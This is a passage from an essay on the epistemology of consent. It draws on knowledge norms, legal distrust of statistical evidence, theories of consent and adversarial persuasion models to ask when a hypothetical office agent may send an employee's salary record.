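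Expected value and the knowledge principle agree about selling the ticket for a cent, but they can disagree about consent. Suppose again that an unauthorized disclosure has a value of −1,000 and an authorized one has a value of 10. At a base rate of 0.97, sending a record without asking has an expected value of 9.7 − 30 = −20.3, so both approaches forbid it. At a base rate of 0.999, the expected value is 9.99 − 1 = 8.99. If the agent can't ask, maximizing expected value now requires sending every record, including those of the people who refuse. Under the knowledge principle, the agent still may not treat "she consented" as a reason.

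Strictly, the principle is about reasons, not acts. Hawthorne and Stanley also consider an offer of five dollars for a ticket with an expected return of two dollars. Selling is the right choice, but "I will lose" is still the wrong reason to sell. The distinction matters in practice for an office agent that keeps records. If the agent relies on the base rate and logs "she consented", another program may later use that entry to justify a disclosure for which a credence of 0.97 is far too low. An accurate entry would be "Consent 97% likely, from the base rate".

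### Acting on a known probability

The philosopher Stephen Schiffer raised the obvious objection that people often act rationally on things they merely think likely. Someone who takes an umbrella because she gives rain a probability of 0.4 doesn't know that it will rain, but she is doing nothing wrong.

Hawthorne and Stanley reply that her reason for taking an umbrella is that rain is likely enough to make one worth carrying, and she can know that. By "likely" they mean likely given everything she knows. Her reason isn't "it will rain", because if she believed that, she might cancel the walk. Similarly, a driver who asks five people the way to a restaurant and hears "left" from three of them knows that the restaurant is more likely to be on the left and may act on that.

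The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* points out a remaining difficulty. Someone may act properly on a credence of 0.7 without being aware of the figure or forming any belief about probabilities. One response, which the philosopher Sarah Moss has developed, is that credences can themselves be knowledge. Another is that reliance comes in degrees, and that people need knowledge only when they rely on something fully, ignoring the possibility that it is false. The second response works well for umbrellas but helps less with the salary record, because the agent can't partially send the record even if it gives her consent partial weight.

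For a program, the reply seems to restore the credence threshold completely. The base-rate agent's local state fixes its credence, so it knows that the probability of consent is at least 0.95. It can treat that as its reason for acting, fully satisfy Hawthorne and Stanley's principle, and still override all 30 refusals.

They say that knowing something is likely may not justify an act that knowing it is true would justify. For example, a driver with a pretty good idea of where the restaurant is may still need to stop and ask. But on their account, expected utility determines when she should stop. Their view therefore also leads to a threshold set by the stakes, with the extra condition that the agent must know the probability.

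Their remarks on conditional orders are harder to answer. Suppose the prison guard knows that 97% of prisoners who run towards a certain wall are trying to escape. He knows that the man running towards it now is probably escaping. But his orders didn't mention probability, and he doesn't know that this man is trying to escape. If an agent's specification reads "send the record if she consents", knowing that she probably consents isn't enough to carry it out. If it reads "send the record if consent is at least 95% likely", the base-rate agent has done as it was told. So the knowledge principle can explain why the two instructions differ, but the designer still has to decide which one to give.

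An agent that asks for consent faces the opposite problem. Hawthorne and Stanley assign probability 1 to whatever a person knows, which seems to permit betting on it at any stakes. Hill and Schechter object that Jill, who has just seen Jack in Providence, would say she knows he isn't in New York but wouldn't stake her children's lives on it. Hawthorne and Stanley suggest that a person may lose knowledge as the stakes rise. On that view, the same "yes" might let the agent know that an employee agreed to a lunch order but not that she agreed to disclose her salary.

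They also suggest judging an act separately from the character behind it. Someone who acts on knowledge may do nothing wrong and still have a dangerous disposition, because she would do the same in an identical-looking case where she was mistaken. This disposition is the main concern for the office agent, because its designer chooses how it will respond to every "yes", genuine or forged, rather than choosing each act. The override rate measures how often that response goes wrong when an employee has refused.

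### Why courts distrust statistics

Courts have long faced the choice between a base rate and individual evidence. In 1941 a bus forced Betty Smith to swerve into a parked car in Winthrop, Massachusetts. She couldn't identify the bus, but only one company, Rapid Transit, ran a line on that street. *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?* recounts that she lost her case, although a civil court is supposed to require only that a claim be more likely true than false. The state's highest court held that "mathematical chances" in her favour were not enough.

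*Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) presents a version of the case in which statistical evidence and eyewitness testimony support about the same probability. The Blue Bus Company owns 70% of the buses in an area where a bus has caused harm. Courts typically won't hold the company liable on that basis, but they will on the word of an eyewitness who is right about 70% of the time.

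The gatecrasher case resembles the office case even more closely. A thousand people attend a stadium event, and only ten have paid. The probability that any given spectator got in without paying is 0.99. If a court convicted all of them on this evidence, 99% of its verdicts would be correct, but it would also convict the ten who paid.

*Liability and Individualized Evidence* (Thomson, 1986) gives an influential account of what is missing. In one of its cases, the facts give a probability of 0.6 that the cab that caused an accident belonged to a company called Red Cab. According to MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes on Thomson, if the court rules against Red Cab on that basis, even a correct verdict is just luck. Thomson's remedy is evidence with a suitable causal connection to the fact in question. For example, a witness says "Red Cab" because a Red Cab vehicle was there. Similarly, an employee's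 consent normally causes the "yes" in the agent's inbox, whereas her decision has almost no effect on her company's base rate of consent.

Enoch and colleagues replace the causal connection with what they call sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if the person would most probably not have held it had it been false. They compare two people who believe that their lottery tickets have lost. One relies only on the million-to-one odds against winning. The other had a better chance of winning but has checked the numbers in a newspaper, which leaves the same one-in-a-million chance of error. Only the newspaper reader seems to know that the ticket lost, and only that person would have believed otherwise if it had won. Similarly, if the bus had belonged to another company, the witness would probably have said so, but Blue Bus would still have owned 70% of the buses.

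A low override rate is close to a form of sensitivity that a designer can measure. If an employee hadn't consented, the agent that asks would most probably not have sent her record, whereas the base-rate agent would have sent it anyway.

Smith objects that sensitivity can depend on facts a court cannot discover. Suppose the bus was a Blue Bus, but the witness has a secret grudge and would have blamed the company regardless. Her testimony isn't sensitive, yet a court that has no reason to doubt her may rely on it. Statistical evidence can also be sensitive. Suppose 100 people carry televisions out of a shop during a riot, and only one of them has paid. Joe stole his on impulse, and if he hadn't, he would have gone home without one and nobody would have suspected him. It would still be wrong to convict him just because 99 of the 100 televisions were stolen.

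The override rate avoids these problems because it describes a procedure rather than a single case. The designer can test the agent on requests that employees have refused, without working out what would have happened to one employee in other circumstances. But the test has to count only refusals by employees whose records somebody has requested. Including other people could make the error rate look too low. A court that relied on the 99% would convict every innocent person who carried a television, but its rate of wrongful conviction would look tiny if the count also included everybody who walked past the shop and took nothing.

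Smith proposes that a verdict needs what he calls normic support. Evidence gives a claim normic support if, given that evidence, the claim's being false would need more explanation than its being true. In an example from Smith's *What Else Justification Could Be*, a computer randomly sets its background to red with a one-in-a-million chance, and to blue otherwise. Its owner switches it on and leaves the room. Bruce, who knows nothing about the random choice, walks in and sees blue. Bruce is more likely than the owner to be wrong that the background is blue, because people sometimes misperceive colours. But an error by Bruce would need an explanation, such as odd lighting, whereas the owner could be wrong just because the computer happened to pick red.

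A "yes" from an employee who never agreed needs an explanation, such as a forger or a fault in the mail system, whereas no explanation is needed if an employee turns out to be one of the 3% who refuse. So normic support, like sensitivity, favours the agent that asks.

Smith's standard and sensitivity disagree about DNA matches. Sometimes the police run a crime-scene sample through a database and find a match with somebody who has no other known link to the crime. An innocent person could match by chance, which needs no special explanation, so Smith's standard would block a conviction on the match alone. Sensitivity would permit it, because if the person who left the sample hadn't committed the crime, there would have been no match. An office agent would face the same question if it received an anonymous voicemail agreeing to a disclosure and compared it with recordings of every employee's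 voice. The override rate seems the better guide here for protecting people who refuse, because if chance matches are rare enough, it hardly matters to them whether a mistaken match would have had a special explanation.

Moss explains the distrust of statistics by arguing that legal proof requires knowledge. A Jotwell review of her work notes that courts routinely strike down attempts to define "reasonable doubt" as a degree of confidence or a probability of guilt, which is puzzling if the standard is just a high threshold. On her view, jurors with only statistics don't know that the defendant is guilty, because they have a moral duty to keep in mind that the defendant may be an exception. Smartt (2020), in *Reconsidering the rule of consideration*, rejects the account because it depends so heavily on this moral rule. Even if the rule doesn't hold in court, it suits consent rather well, since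 an agent can usually find out whether an employee is an exception by asking her.

### When demanding individual evidence causes more errors

*Statistical Evidence* (2022), a law review article, argues that courts should overcome their distrust of statistics and let them support a conviction or a civil judgment without any other evidence. Enoch and colleagues defend the distinction between statistical and individual evidence, but deny that the law should value knowledge for its own sake. They ask readers to choose between two legal systems for their children. System A convicts only when the guilt of the accused is known. System B doesn't meet this standard but convicts fewer innocent people. They call preferring System A "epistemological fetishism". In *Sensitivity, safety, and the law*, Enoch and Spectre (2019) remain sceptical about letting such epistemological considerations set legal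 policy.

Enoch and colleagues think sensitivity should matter in law for a practical reason, which they adapt from the legal scholar Chris Sanchirico. Suppose John is outside the stadium, deciding whether to buy a ticket. If the court will convict him based on the share of gatecrashers in the crowd, he can expect the same verdict whether he pays or not, so the law gives him no reason to pay.

This argument is even stronger for consent. A criminal court tries to find out what somebody did, and a more accurate method is better at that. A rule requiring consent also exists to give the employee control over what happens to her record. If the agent relies on the base rate, she can object, without appealing to a theory of knowledge, that she has no control because the record goes to the bank whatever she decides.

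The charge of fetishism still has some force, because individual evidence can increase the total number of errors. Suppose employees are bad at answering e-mail, and only 90% of those who consent reply "yes". The agent that asks then withholds 97 records that it could have sent and sends 0.6 that it shouldn't have, for a total of 97.6 errors. The base-rate agent makes only 30. But these errors aren't equally bad. If each unauthorized disclosure counts as a loss of 1,000 and each authorized record withheld as a loss of 10, the agent that asks loses 970 + 600 = 1,570, and the base-rate agent loses 30,000.

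If the threshold, evidence and requests stay the same, also requiring a "yes" can't increase unauthorized disclosures, because it only removes some of the agent's acts. Smith makes the same point about normic support, which is meant to work alongside a probability threshold and would never make a conviction easier to obtain. System A can convict more innocent people than System B only if it differs in some other way, such as accepting weak testimony.

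Ignoring statistics altogether is a different policy, and it can increase the number of overrides. Enoch and Fisher observe in *Sense and "Sensitivity"* that courts often do this, treating statistical evidence as inadmissible even when it is as probable as individual evidence that they accept. Suppose only one employee in ten agrees to a certain kind of request. A "yes" then has a probability of only 0.098/0.116, or about 0.84, of being genuine. An agent that accounts for the base rate will see that this is below 0.95 and look for better evidence. An agent that ignores the base rate, and treats consent and refusal as equally likely beforehand, will compute 0.98 and send the record. For every 1,000 requests, it will send 98 records with consent and 18 without, because it still overrides 2% of refusals and there are now 900 of them.

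## Which fact counts as consent and which evidence of it will do

A "yes" in the agent's inbox is better evidence of consent than a base rate, but it proves only that somebody typed the word. How strong the evidence is depends on what consent is, and philosophers disagree about that.

On attitudinal accounts, the employee consents by making up her mind, whether or not anybody finds out. In Oxford Podcasts' *How to Think About Rape like a lawyer* (2026), the legal philosopher Kimberly Ferzan, who holds this view, gives the example of a neighbour who takes a short cut across her lawn. If she sees him coming and thinks "that's fine", he has her permission and doesn't trespass. He may still be to blame, since he doesn't know he has permission and may not care. Ferzan mainly argues that a person has the right to decide what to allow across her own boundaries, so her permission shouldn't depend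 on anyone else having heard it.

Communicative accounts treat consent as a public act, like making a promise. In most of them, the employee must also intend her reply to give permission, or must have decided to give it as well as saying so. A more radical version drops this mental condition, so her reply counts as consent whatever she was thinking.

Dougherty (2018), in *Affirmative Consent and Due Diligence*, describes a case on which these views disagree. Anya e-mails Brittney asking to borrow her car. Brittney decides that she can, but a commotion in the office distracts her before she answers, and Camila secretly replies yes from Brittney's account. Although the message Anya relied on is a forgery, she has Brittney's consent on an attitudinal account, but not on a communicative one.

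The choice of account changes the agent's credence even when its evidence stays the same. Suppose it has received 1,000 "yes" replies, of the following kinds:

| What lies behind the "yes" | Replies | Attitude alone | Attitude and act | Act alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She sent it and had decided to agree | 960 | Consent | Consent | Consent |
| She sent it without meaning to agree | 30 | None | None | Consent |
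| Someone else sent it, but she had decided to agree | 5 | Consent | None | None |
| Someone else sent it, and she had not decided to agree | 5 | None | None | None |
| Share with consent | | 0.965 | 0.960 | 0.990 |

With a threshold of 0.99, the agent may send these records only if the act alone counts as consent. A specification that requires the agent to be "at least 99% sure of consent" is therefore incomplete unless it also states which fact the agent must be 99% sure of.

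The difference matters even more for a knowledge precondition. If consent is an attitude, the agent can only infer it. If people sometimes type "yes" without meaning it, an agent that watched the employee type her reply would still not know that she had consented, and no improvement to the mail system would help. The agent can observe an act, at least in principle, so a designer who could rule out forgery and misfiling would give the agent knowledge of it.

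### Why consent might have to be observable

Bolinger (2019) argues in *Moral Risk and Communicating Consent* that the act suffices, starting from what people use consent for. In a world without consent, operating on someone would be permissible if he stably and autonomously wanted the operation, and would wrong him otherwise. Arnold asks Beth for surgery that he doesn't strictly need but that would probably improve his life. Beth can't be sure that he wants it, because he may be insincere and people are often bad judges of their own desires. If she operates and he didn't really want it, she has seriously wronged him and may owe him compensation, whereas declining wrongs nobody. If Beth is conscientious, she might well decline, and then Arnold can't get his operation.

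Consent solves their problem because it lets Arnold take over the risk. Once he has consented, Beth doesn't violate his rights by operating, even if he was deceiving himself about what he wanted. But this works only if Beth can tell that he has consented. If consent requires an inner state, Arnold could sign the form and say that he understands the risks without being in that state, and Beth would again risk violating his rights. Bolinger points out that most communicative accounts have the same defect, since they require an intention that Beth can't observe either.

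Attitudinal theorists reply that Beth would at least be blameless if she had good reason to believe Arnold. Bolinger thinks this isn't enough, because a conscientious surgeon wants to avoid wronging her patient, and the prospect of being excused afterwards isn't a reason to think the operation is permissible.

Promises already work the way Bolinger recommends for consent. Someone who says "I promise" insincerely is still bound, because otherwise nobody could safely rely on a promise. By analogy, a person consents if she either meets the conditions of whatever account is correct for ordinary, sincere cases, or communicates that she consents and doesn't cancel the message. Communication gives the recipient permission only if the recipient's best available evidence doesn't undermine it. If an office agent's files show that a manager threatened an employee into replying "yes", that evidence undermines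 her reply, so the reply doesn't give the agent permission.

Alexander, Hurd and Westen (2016), in *Consent Does Not Require Communication*, accept that a promise needs communication but deny that consent does. Bolinger can agree, because she argues that communication can be enough for consent and leaves open whether a private decision can be enough too. So on her account, too, Ferzan's neighbour may have permission to cross the lawn. Bolinger does disagree with attitudinal theorists about the 30 employees in the table who replied "yes" without meaning to agree. She says these employees may have consented, and the theorists say they didn't.

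That is a lot to hold people to, so Bolinger limits which behaviour can count. The publicity condition requires it to be public knowledge in the community that the behaviour communicates consent. The burdens condition requires that every member of the community can generally avoid the behaviour without undue burden. Somebody who tells a flatmate "feel free to borrow my car" and says where the key is can't complain when the flatmate takes the car, even if the offer was thoughtless. Everyone knows what such words mean, and it is very easy not to say them.

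A "yes" in reply to a clear question about the salary record should pass both tests. Silence, which the agent with the Friday deadline treats as agreement, is much more doubtful. Bolinger counts the burden of avoiding a signal over a whole life, not just on one occasion. To avoid consenting by silence, the employee would have to read and answer every such message on time, even when she is ill or on holiday. The burdens condition becomes stricter as mistakes become more serious. Even an "approve" button could fail it if the employee sees fifty requests a day and has to study each one to avoid giving away something important.

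### Who answers for a mistake

Bolinger divides blameless mistakes about consent into two kinds. In a reasonable error, the person didn't intend to consent but did something that communicates consent and meets both conditions. She is therefore partly responsible for the mistake, which affects whether she was wronged. In a merely rational error, the recipient had good evidence of consent, but the person neither consented nor did anything that communicates consent.

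Her example of a rational error is a case called Mix-up. A nurse hands a doctor a consent form with a patient's signature on it and says that he saw the patient sign. In fact, the patient neither signed the form nor agrees to the surgery. The doctor has excellent reason to believe that the patient consented, and nobody could blame her for operating, but if she operates, she still violates the patient's rights and owes the patient compensation.

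An office agent that acts on a forged "yes" is in the doctor's position, however high its credence. Raising the threshold makes such cases rarer, but it doesn't shift the loss to the employee. Of the 1,000 replies in the table, acting on the 30 unintended ones is a reasonable error if the request was clear and a "yes" was easy to avoid. Acting on the five replies forged in the names of employees who hadn't agreed is a rational error. The company would have to compensate those employees, since the agent has no money. Bolinger argues that somebody has to bear the loss from a blameless mistake, and that it would be unfair to leave it with the person whose rights the mistake violated. The argument is even stronger if the other side benefits from the error, as a company does when an agent saves it from checking by hand.

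This division also gives a designer a reason to track the two error rates separately, because clearer wording should reduce unintended replies but not forged ones.

Even good evidence of consent isn't enough to act on when a much stronger signal is easy to get and a mistake would do serious harm, mostly to the person whose consent is in question. Bolinger's example is someone who takes friendliness and apparent flirting as consent to intimacy when he could simply ask. An office agent that can write to the employee therefore may not rely on her having agreed to something similar last year.

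The cost formula for asking often gives the same advice, but for a different reason. There, an agent that skips a cheap question makes a poor bet. On Bolinger's account, if the weaker signal doesn't make it rational to assume consent, the agent has no permission at all. (She mentions a milder version in which it has permission but is to blame for not checking.)

Dougherty reaches a similar practical conclusion without deciding what consent is. Anyone who needs another person's consent for an action has what he calls a duty of due diligence, which requires them either not to perform the action or to first investigate adequately whether the other person is willing. How much investigation is adequate depends on the stakes and on how burdensome it would be to find out more. Anya met this duty because e-mail is a sensible way of asking for a car and visiting Brittney's office to make sure would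 be excessive, but she would have to check further if doing so were no burden at all.

Dougherty thinks that acting without investigating whether the other person is willing wrongs her even if she is, though much less seriously than acting against her will. On this view, an agent that relies on the base rate overrides every refusal and also does a lesser wrong to the employees who agree, since it releases their records without finding out what any of them wanted.

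### When knowledge of consent may not be enough

The discussion of lotteries and base rates was about whether an agent must know that somebody has consented before acting. Lackey (2021) argues in *Sexual Consent and Epistemic Agency* that a person can have this knowledge and still not be entitled to act on it.

In Lackey's Secondhand Knowledge case, Sally tells a few friends that she consents to having sex that evening with Sam, a classmate. The friends know her well and reliably pass this on to Sam. He has good reason to trust them, so he comes to know that Sally consents. Lackey thinks that he still may not act as if she had consented until he hears it from her. Hearing it from more friends, say six instead of four, wouldn't change this.

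Acting on the friends' reports still seems wrong, and neither a credence threshold nor a low override rate explains why. Each additional friend raises Sam's credence. The reports are also sensitive to what Sally said, since reliable friends wouldn't have told Sam she said it if she hadn't. So his evidence has none of the faults of a base rate.

According to Lackey, Sam lacks the right kind of evidence, which is firsthand evidence from Sally. Only she can waive her right not to be touched, and she is normally in the best position to know whether she has. Dougherty also thinks sexual consent requires firsthand testimony, because the stakes are high.

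Steglich-Petersen and Munch, in *Proper address and epistemic conditions for acting on sexual consent*, share the verdict on Sam but reject this explanation. Firsthand evidence can mislead too, since people misspeak or say things they don't mean. The paper's example is Lisa, an expert in body language who can tell real consent from consent that only looks real. Someone who cared only about reliability should prefer Lisa's word to that of the person whose consent is in question. If secondhand evidence can be more reliable than firsthand evidence, it is hard to see why it should never be enough.

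Sam could easily have asked Sally, but Steglich-Petersen and Munch don't think his failure to ask fully explains why it was wrong to rely on the friends. They accept that people have a duty to make easy checks when the stakes are high. But in a version of the case where Sam has no opportunity to check beforehand, it still seems wrong for him to rely on the friends, although it would have been acceptable to rely on the same words from Sally herself.

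Their own explanation is that Sam doesn't know that Sally consented, because she didn't. On their view, consent is a speech act that must be properly addressed to the person receiving the permission, and Sally spoke about Sam without addressing him.

Steglich-Petersen and Munch give another example, about disclosing personal information. While Desdemona is absent, Othello says to Iago and Roderigo, "I consent to Desdemona talking about me with my therapist." Steglich-Petersen and Munch say that he hasn't yet given her permission, and that his friends might sensibly encourage him to do so. If he writes to her instead, he has consented even if she never opens the letter. Consent must therefore be addressed to the person receiving permission, but that person doesn't have to have read it.

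A case of eavesdropping helps separate the two explanations. Suppose Sam arrives early and overhears Sally telling her friends. He now has firsthand evidence, which is what Lackey asked for, but he seems no more entitled to act than before. The address condition explains this, because Sally still wasn't speaking to him.

The condition has an awkward consequence, which is clearest in a medical case. Desirée tells her friends that she consents to the life-saving surgery planned for the next day, then loses consciousness before she can tell the surgeon. Her friends tell the surgeon what she said. Steglich-Petersen and Munch have to say that she didn't consent. They soften this by distinguishing what a person wants from the directions she has given. The surgeon has excellent evidence of what Desirée wants, and with her life at stake it may be right to act on that evidence without her consent.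 That is a reasonable view of the surgeon, though many people would find it more natural to say that Desirée consented and her friends passed it on.

Attitudinal accounts can't use the address condition, because an attitude isn't addressed to anyone, and Steglich-Petersen and Munch count this against these accounts. People often learn about one another's attitudes secondhand and rightly act on what they learn, for example by making amends to a friend after hearing from someone else that she is upset. If consent is just another attitude, defenders of attitudinal accounts need some other explanation of why Sam has to hear from Sally.

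Alex Guerrero's "The Epistemology of Consent" emphasizes the amount of evidence. As *Elusive Consent* explains, he holds that a justified belief in consent requires more evidence as the moral stakes rise, and that acting on too little evidence takes an objectionable risk with another person's autonomy. This is close to a threshold rule in which t depends on the harm of a mistake. Guerrero concedes that what more a person must do is "hard to state in a general way".

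*Elusive Consent* tries to make the demand more specific by adapting Lewis's idea of properly ignored possibilities to the question of whether a person would still consent if she knew all the features of what she is agreeing to. Someone who receives a "yes" may usually ignore unconventional objections, but not ones that the context makes likely or that the other person has raised. For example, a meat-eater who meets someone at a vegan rally can't assume that she wouldn't object to meat-eating.

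This standard determines what the office agent must check as well as how sure it must be. Suppose the salary record also lists sick pay, and the employee recently asked the agent to keep her illness private. Her "yes" to "May I send your salary record?" may be genuine, but the agent can't ignore the possibility that she has forgotten what the record contains. It should tell her that the record lists sick pay and ask again. Like a threshold rule, and unlike Lewis's account of knowledge, the standard isn't factive, because a justified belief can be false.

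### Approval that another agent passes on

Suppose a software assistant handles the employee's correspondence and tells the office agent, "She has approved sending her salary record to the bank." Even if the assistant is honest, this statement could mean several different things.

Steglich-Petersen and Munch distinguish conveying consent from merely reporting it. If Thomas asks Lisa to tell Sophia that she may borrow his lawn mower, Lisa conveys his consent, because he started the chain of communication and intended her message to give Sophia permission. If he only mentions to Lisa that Sophia may borrow it, and Lisa passes this on unasked, Sophia learns what Thomas would allow but doesn't yet have his consent. Lisa can't repair this on her own initiative. For the office agent, the distinction could matter as follows:

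| What the employee did | Relayed approvals | Employees willing | Consent properly addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked her assistant to tell the office agent to go ahead | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| Remarked to her assistant that she wouldn't mind | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Said nothing, and the assistant guessed | 20 | 15 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 995 | 900 |

At a threshold of 0.99, the agent may send the record if consent is an attitude (credence 0.995) but not if consent must be properly addressed (credence 0.90). A more reliable channel between the two agents wouldn't raise the lower credence, because nothing went wrong in transmission in the 80 cases where the employee made a remark. The assistant would have to pass on what she said and whether she asked it to tell anyone. Designs built on confirmation events record this kind of detail.

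A relay doesn't need to be human to convey consent. Steglich-Petersen and Munch see no difference in principle between a text message and a paper note that a friend delivers. Either conveys consent if the employee initiated it. Many bank forms would meet this condition. If she signs a form at the bank authorizing her employer to release her salary, and gives it to the bank to pass on, the bank conveys her consent even though it has an interest in the result.

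It also matters whom the person consenting thought she was addressing. In an example from Dougherty's earlier work, two nurses explain a low-risk procedure to a patient and watch him sign a consent form. The doctor then relies on what they say without looking at the form. Steglich-Petersen and Munch suggest this is acceptable either because the nurses convey the patient's consent to the doctor, or because the patient addressed the hospital as a whole and the nurses only report his consent. A report is enough if the consent was properly addressed to begin with. In another of their cases, Jackie tells Bruno over dinner that he may share her medical history with their colleagues. Bruno forgets overnight, and Lars, who was at the dinner, reminds him. Bruno may then rely on what Lars says.

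If the employee tells the company's personnel system that the company may send her record, any of the company's agents can rely on an accurate report of that, but they can't if she only said it while chatting with her own assistant. A designer could avoid much of the uncertainty by having the request state who it is made for.

Bolinger's conditions lead to a similar result for different reasons. The employee can hardly be responsible for communicating consent if she had no reason to expect her assistant to turn casual remarks into approvals. An office agent that sends the record because of such an approval may be making the same kind of rational error as in Mix-up. And if the agent can easily write to her directly, it shouldn't rely on a weaker signal like a relayed approval of uncertain origin.

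### What carries over to the office

Most of this applies beyond sex and surgery. Bolinger wants an account that also covers borrowing a mug or swapping seats on a flight, and Dougherty states the duty of due diligence for any action that needs consent. Steglich-Petersen and Munch's examples include one about a lawn mower and two about disclosing personal information. The distinction between wronging someone and being to blame for it applies to salary records as well as operations.

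Lackey's demand for firsthand evidence is much harder to defend outside sexual consent. Dougherty accepts it for sex, where the stakes are very high and the other person is normally present, but lets Anya rely on an e-mail for the car. Access to a salary record is more sensitive than most loans of a car, but the employee is usually somewhere else and can reasonably consent through an intermediary. A complete ban on relayed approval would therefore be hard to justify, although the agent should normally write to her when that is easy.

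The surgeon's freedom to act on Desirée's wishes without her consent doesn't extend to the agent either. The surgeon has that freedom because Desirée would die otherwise and can't be asked in time. A delayed mortgage application isn't comparable, so the agent shouldn't send the record if it knows only that the employee would probably be happy to have it sent.

An agent sending a file from an office has less chance to correct a mistake about consent than Sam does. Steglich-Petersen and Munch allow that Sam might act if Sally had asked a trustworthy friend to convey her consent to him, but he would have to watch for any sign that she had changed her mind, and stop if she had. Bolinger notes that accidental consent is less of a danger in drawn-out interactions, because the person can notice the misunderstanding and stop it. Sending a file takes only a moment, and the employee may not find out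 until the bank has read it, so the agent has to settle any doubts about her consent before it acts.

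## Adversaries who push credence over the threshold

A mistaken "yes" can be an accident or the work of somebody who wants the salary record and knows the agent's rule. In the second case, the agent's credence depends partly on what that person chooses to do. Halpern and Tuttle (1993), in *Knowledge, probability, and adversaries*, argue that a probability is well defined only once the modeller has fixed the adversary's choices.

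### Three kinds of adversary

Suppose an outsider can forge replies in the employee's name. The probability that a "yes" is genuine depends on whether he forges one whenever she refuses or never forges. If the modeller has no probability for the outsider's choice, the "yes" has no overall probability of being genuine, and the modeller needs a separate probability space for each thing the outsider might do. Halpern and Tuttle's first kind of adversary makes all the choices in a system that aren't a matter of chance, including the outsider's choice here.

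They explain the other two with a bet. An opponent can offer the agent a one-dollar ticket that pays 1/α dollars if φ is true. The bet is safe if the agent at least breaks even on average, however the opponent decides when to offer it. This opponent is the second adversary, and whether the bet is safe depends on how much she knows. If neither side has seen how a fair coin landed, an even bet on heads is safe. But if the opponent has seen the coin, she can choose to offer the bet only when it shows tails, so the agent can't safely accept, even though it has the same information in both cases.

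The third adversary chooses the moment of the bet, which matters if the agent has no clock. Suppose somebody tosses a fair coin ten times, and the agent can't tell how many tosses there have been. The agent bets that the latest toss was tails. An adversary who waits for the first heads before offering the bet loses only if all ten tosses are tails, so the agent's probability of winning is 1/1024.

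The second adversary causes the most trouble for consent. In the company where 97% of employees agree to such requests, suppose those who agree have already sent their records to the bank. A clerk at the bank then asks the office agent for the other 30 employees' records. An agent that relies on the base rate will have a credence of 0.97 that each of them consents, and it will be wrong all 30 times.

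If an opponent knows whether the employee has consented, the agent can safely bet on her consent only if it knows that she has. If it doesn't know, its local state is compatible with situations in which she hasn't consented, and the opponent can offer the bet only in such situations. So a threshold that has to be safe against a fully informed opponent is equivalent to the knowledge precondition.

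The agent can do better against less extreme opponents if it treats the request itself as evidence. Its prior should be the share of requests it receives that have consent, which may be much lower than the share of employees who consent.

### Choosing the evidence

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) study an adversary who chooses the investigation but must report its result truthfully. In their example, a prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible, and a judge convicts if guilt is at least as probable as innocence. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. Without an investigation the judge acquits everyone, and with a perfect one she convicts 30%.

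The prosecutor's best investigation incriminates all the guilty defendants and three in seven of the innocent ones. Out of 1,000 defendants, that is 300 guilty and 300 innocent people. For each of these 600, the judge sees only an incriminating result, so her credence in guilt is exactly 0.5, and she convicts. She reasons correctly and knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. The only limit on him is that her credences must average to the prior, which Kamenica and Gentzkow call Bayes plausibility. Here the average is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3.

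Now suppose the bank chooses which check the office agent runs before sending a record. The prior is again 0.3 and the threshold t is 0.9. The bank's best check gives a favourable result for all 300 employees who consent and for about 33 of the 700 who don't. A favourable result raises the agent's credence to 300/333, or 0.9, and the agent sends the record, overriding about 4.8% of refusals.

No other check can do worse damage. Zamir and Moses's averaging theorem limits the override rate of any agent that follows the threshold rule, and the limit is highest when the agent acts in every case with consent, as it does here. With r for the prior,

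$$\text{override rate} \le \frac{r}{1-r} \cdot \frac{1-t}{t}.$$

This ceiling is the prior odds of consent times (1 − t)/t. With r = 0.3 and t = 0.9, it is 3/7 × 1/9 = 1/21, or about 0.048. For Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge, whose threshold is 0.5, it is 3/7.

The adversary also removes any margin of safety. When nobody interferes, an agent with a threshold of 0.9 will often act at higher credences, so fewer than a tenth of its acts lack consent. With the bank's check, its credence is exactly 0.9 whenever it sends a record, so a tenth of the records are sent without consent.

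| Prior | Threshold | Ceiling on the override rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.048 |
| 0.3 | 0.99 | 0.004 |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.26 |
| 0.97 | 0.95 | 1.70 |

The limit in the last row protects nobody, because an override rate can't exceed 1 anyway. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender gains nothing from persuasion if the receiver would already do what the sender wants. At a prior of 0.97, the agent sends the record unless something lowers its credence, so the bank's best plan is now to choose a check that reveals nothing. Whether an employee's refusal stops the agent then depends on whoever decides what the agent sees.

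A designer can get a ceiling that doesn't depend on the prior by also setting a minimum for the strength of the evidence. Halpern and Pucella, in *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge*, consider tests that are usually right, such as a randomized test of whether a number is prime. They treat a "Yes" from such a test as evidence, not as a high probability, and measure its weight without using a prior:

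$$\text{weight} = \frac{P(\text{answer} \mid \text{fact true})}{P(\text{answer} \mid \text{fact true}) + P(\text{answer} \mid \text{fact false})}.$$

If a "yes" arrives in 98% of cases with consent and 2% of cases without, its weight is 0.98/(0.98 + 0.02) = 0.98 in every company. An agent that acts only on evidence with a weight of at least 0.98 needs evidence at least 49 times as probable with consent as without it, so its override rate is at most 1/49, even if 97% of employees consent. It still needs the credence threshold for companies where few people consent.

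### Choosing when to stop

An adversary could instead supply evidence piece by piece and stop as soon as the agent's credence reaches t. A theorem that the mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939 implies that patience does not guarantee eventual success.

Let L be the probability of all the evidence so far if the employee has consented, divided by its probability if she hasn't. L starts at 1. With a prior of 0.3, the agent's credence reaches 0.9 when L reaches 21. If she hasn't consented, each new piece of evidence may raise or lower L, but on average L stays the same or falls. L then behaves like a gambler's wealth in a fair or unfavourable game. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2023) builds on this analogy to get measures of evidence that stay valid whenever somebody decides to stop collecting it.

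A gambler who starts with one dollar and can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 21 chance of ever reaching 21 dollars. If the chance were higher, stopping at 21 would yield more than one dollar on average, which is impossible in such a game. Ville's inequality states this for any target x above 1:

$$P(L \text{ ever reaches } x \mid \text{no consent}) \le \frac{1}{x}.$$

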